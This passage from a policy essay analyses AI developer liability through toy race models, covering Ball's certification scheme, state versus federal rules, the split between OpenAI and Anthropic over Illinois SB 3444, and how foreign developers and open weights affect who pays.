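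Developers with and without a certificate would compete in the same race. Suppose that, of the 1.5 that liability adds to the cost of each unit of speed, 1.2 comes from misuse by customers, which a certificate removes, and 0.3 from the developer's own accidents. If neither developer has a certificate, the leader's chance of winning is 58%. If only the leader has one, its cost per unit of speed falls to 1.3 while the follower's stays at 3.5, and the leader's chance rises to 73%. If both have one, the leader's chance is 64%.

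The leader also has more to gain from joining. With a prize of 90, a certificate raises its expected profit by about 17 if the follower stays out and by 16 if the follower joins. Once the leader has joined, a certificate raises the follower's expected profit by only about 5. If certification costs each of them 8, the leader will buy it and the follower won't.

The developers would then race faster, because the leader would face a lower charge. If certification did nothing for safety, their combined speed would rise from 15 units to 18.75, and expected harm from 22.5 to 28.1. To return expected harm to 22.5 at those speeds, the private body's standards would have to cut the leader's risk per unit of speed by about 27%. That is possible, since Ball intends the standards to be demanding, but the scheme depends on their achieving a cut of that size.

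Ball expects several private bodies to compete, and some might specialise in startups or open models. This could make a certificate affordable for the follower, but it could also tempt developers to choose the most lenient body, which is why step 5 is severe. If a badly supervised developer causes a major accident, another developer can lose its protection because it used the same body. A careful company would therefore have reason to avoid a body that attracts careless ones.

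Ball offers a weaker version in which protection stops at a fixed amount of damage, such as $500 million, or at a certain number of deaths. Above that point, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, or they could give it no advantage. Under the second option, certified and uncertified developers would face the same rule for the largest accidents. SB 3444 would instead protect developers from liability for those accidents.

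### Fifty states and one market

Most American liability law comes from the states, so a rule that covers every developer in one state may differ from the rule in the next. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that these differences would hurt small developers most. State legislators were considering more than 1,000 AI bills at the time, and developers sell the same product across the country. For each new law, they would need lawyers to interpret phrases such as "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk". Large companies have departments for this work, but a small one may not be able to afford it. Frazier also warned of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without making their systems safer.

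Weil replied that strict liability avoids the problem because it prescribes no precautions that could vary between states, so companies have the same reason everywhere to make their systems safer. Weil added that even the basic principles of negligence differ little from state to state.

Weil is right about pure strict liability, but the bills he defends are more complicated. The Rhode Island bills had thresholds, covered only harm to non-users and, in the 2026 version, included a defence based on the standard for human workers. Another state could choose differently on each point. That wouldn't change how a developer tests a model, but the developer would need lawyers to find out what it might owe. This legal cost is roughly the same for a large company and a small one, and a fixed cost can drive the weaker company out of the race, as in the earlier example of a fee for taking part.

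Thresholds address part of Frazier's objection because they exclude most small developers from the new rules, but they don't help a small company that trains one very large model.

If only some states had strict liability, the charge would probably be too small but nearly equal across developers. Rhode Island, for example, has roughly one in 300 Americans, so developers that sell nationally can all expect about that share of their accidents to happen there. If that state alone had strict liability and careful developers owed nothing elsewhere, the charge in the contest would fall from 1.5 to about 0.005 per unit of speed, which would be the same for every solvent developer and too small to deter any of them. Small developers that sell in only a few states would face a different charge, but AI companies rarely do this.

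Weil accepts that a federal liability rule would be more consistent, and that Congress could combine it with compulsory insurance and safety tests. Frazier also wants Congress to act, but mainly to stop the states from regulating AI. When he and Weil were writing in June 2025, the House had passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules. Weil objected that the moratorium would remove the states' rules without replacing them. The Senate dropped it, and states went on passing AI laws.

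In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a licensing system in the draft much like the one Ball proposed. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. This would give them a common duty to be audited rather than to pay for harm.

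SB 3444's shield and reporting duties would end if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. A federal override would help step 5 of the argument by treating developers in all states alike. But if Congress removed state liability rules without adding its own, the equal charge would be zero, and step 4 would fail.

### What the companies supported

OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, as Wired first reported in April 2026. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations told Munis that transparency laws should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and reports of dangerous incidents. It would also make developers liable if their models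 caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

OpenAI's support for a liability shield is weak evidence about whether liability is neutral. An equal charge can lower every developer's profits without changing their ranking. In the earlier market example, a charge of 3 cut both developers' profits by more than half, so a developer that expected liability to leave its position unchanged would still have good reason to avoid it.

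If OpenAI and Anthropic cared only about profit and expected to benefit equally from the liability shield, both would have backed it. Anthropic may expect liability to cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. SB 3261 is consistent with this, because a rule about harm to children would probably affect OpenAI more. OpenAI already faces lawsuits over teenagers who used ChatGPT.

Other explanations fit just as well. Anthropic may believe that a shield would be dangerous, or it may value its reputation for caution among customers and staff. Opposing a bill that seemed likely to fail also had little downside for it. Munis describes the dispute as part of a longer feud between the two companies, whose chief executives have publicly criticised each other's approach to safety.

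Companies may also back rules they already follow. When Anthropic endorsed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers had already adopted. A company with a published safety protocol would meet the conditions of SB 3444 just as easily, which may help explain OpenAI's support.

Worry about losing ground to Alphabet would not clearly have led OpenAI to support the bill. When an accident is too large for a young company to pay for, a richer rival such as Alphabet has more to lose from liability, so a shield helps it more. In the example of a leader with assets of 100 and a follower with 20, removing all liability raises the leader's chance of winning from 48% to 67%. OpenAI may have cared more about its own costs, or thought it had as much to lose as Alphabet.

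The two companies had also disagreed over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that relied partly on negligence liability. OpenAI opposed it and Anthropic cautiously supported it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. Both backed Illinois SB 315, which gives victims no right to sue. This suggests liability divides developers more than reporting and audits do, but two companies and a handful of bills are too few to show why.

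### Rivals abroad

A domestic liability rule can also apply to foreign companies. If a Chinese company sells a chatbot to people in California and the chatbot injures someone there, a California court can usually hear the case and will normally apply California law, because the harm happened there. Chinese and American developers that do business in the United States therefore face much the same rule for harm to Americans.

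American developers can face American lawsuits from victims all over the world, while foreign developers usually face them only over harm in the United States. The parents of the Lebanese teenager Mathias Habib were able to sue OpenAI in San Francisco, where it has its headquarters. If he had been using a Chinese chatbot, a court there probably couldn't have heard the case.

A victim who wins a judgment against a foreign developer must still collect the money. If the developer has offices, bank accounts or data centres in the United States, an American court can seize those assets. If its assets are all abroad, the victim must ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, and that court may refuse. A company that depends on American customers has a reason to pay anyway, because it could lose the market if it refuses. A company that earns little in the United States has much less reason to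 pay.

Weil concedes that tort liability doesn't by itself stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules, or solve the wider problem of international coordination. He suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but says this may not be feasible.

The lottery contest shows how foreign developers could gain while the ranking of domestic developers stays the same. Suppose speed costs the domestic leader 1 per unit, the domestic follower 2 and a foreign developer 2.5. Liability adds 1.5 per unit for any developer that victims can collect from.

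| Who pays the charge | Domestic leader's chance | Domestic follower's chance | Foreign developer's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| All three | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Only the domestic developers | 41% | 18% | 41% |

When only the domestic developers pay, the leader is still 2.3 times as likely to win as the follower, as it was without liability. Both domestic developers' chances of winning have fallen by the same proportion, and the foreign developer has gained all that they lost, which makes it as likely to win as the domestic leader. If victims could collect from the foreign developer one time in three, its charge would be 0.5 and its chance of winning 33%.

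The charge still makes the race safer when only the domestic developers pay it. With a prize of 90, the three developers' combined speed falls from 32.7 units to 21.2, compared with 18 when all three pay. That is 78% of the reduction achieved by charging all three, although the foreign developer races almost three times as fast as before. Gan's model is less encouraging, because restraint by one lab out of three achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

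Foreign developers gain less if they start far behind. In Gan's model, a one-year head start gives a lab 2.5-to-1 odds of beating a rival, or a 71% chance. If liability delayed every American developer by four months, an American lab that started a year ahead of a foreign one would still have a 65% chance of beating it, and its lead over American rivals wouldn't change. A one-year delay would erase its lead over the foreign lab.

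Open weights weaken the rule further, because a foreign developer can publish a model without selling anything in the United States, and American companies can download and run it. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version for five years after release. But the bill exempts companies that merely deploy a model. If the foreign developer has no American assets, victims have nobody to collect from under strict liability, though they could still sue the company that deployed the model for negligence.

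An American developer that published the same model would have to pay in full. Ball thinks almost any liability rule would amount to strict liability for open models, since a court could fault them for lacking the stronger safeguards that a closed model can always have. American companies might respond by keeping their weights private. Customers who wanted an open model would then have to get it from a foreign developer that American courts can't easily reach.

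Foreign products can even add to a domestic developer's liability. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup sold mainly to Westerners and that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had injured someone, he argues, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if it had little to do with the accident. The startup could sell a riskier product while an American company paid for part of the harm.

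Model theft causes a similar problem. Weil points out that AI companies may be liable for harm that follows a security breach and still be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign government. A rival that stole the leading company's model would benefit from that company's work without taking on its liability. For the most advanced models, he thinks the government may need to set security rules and directly help companies defend themselves.
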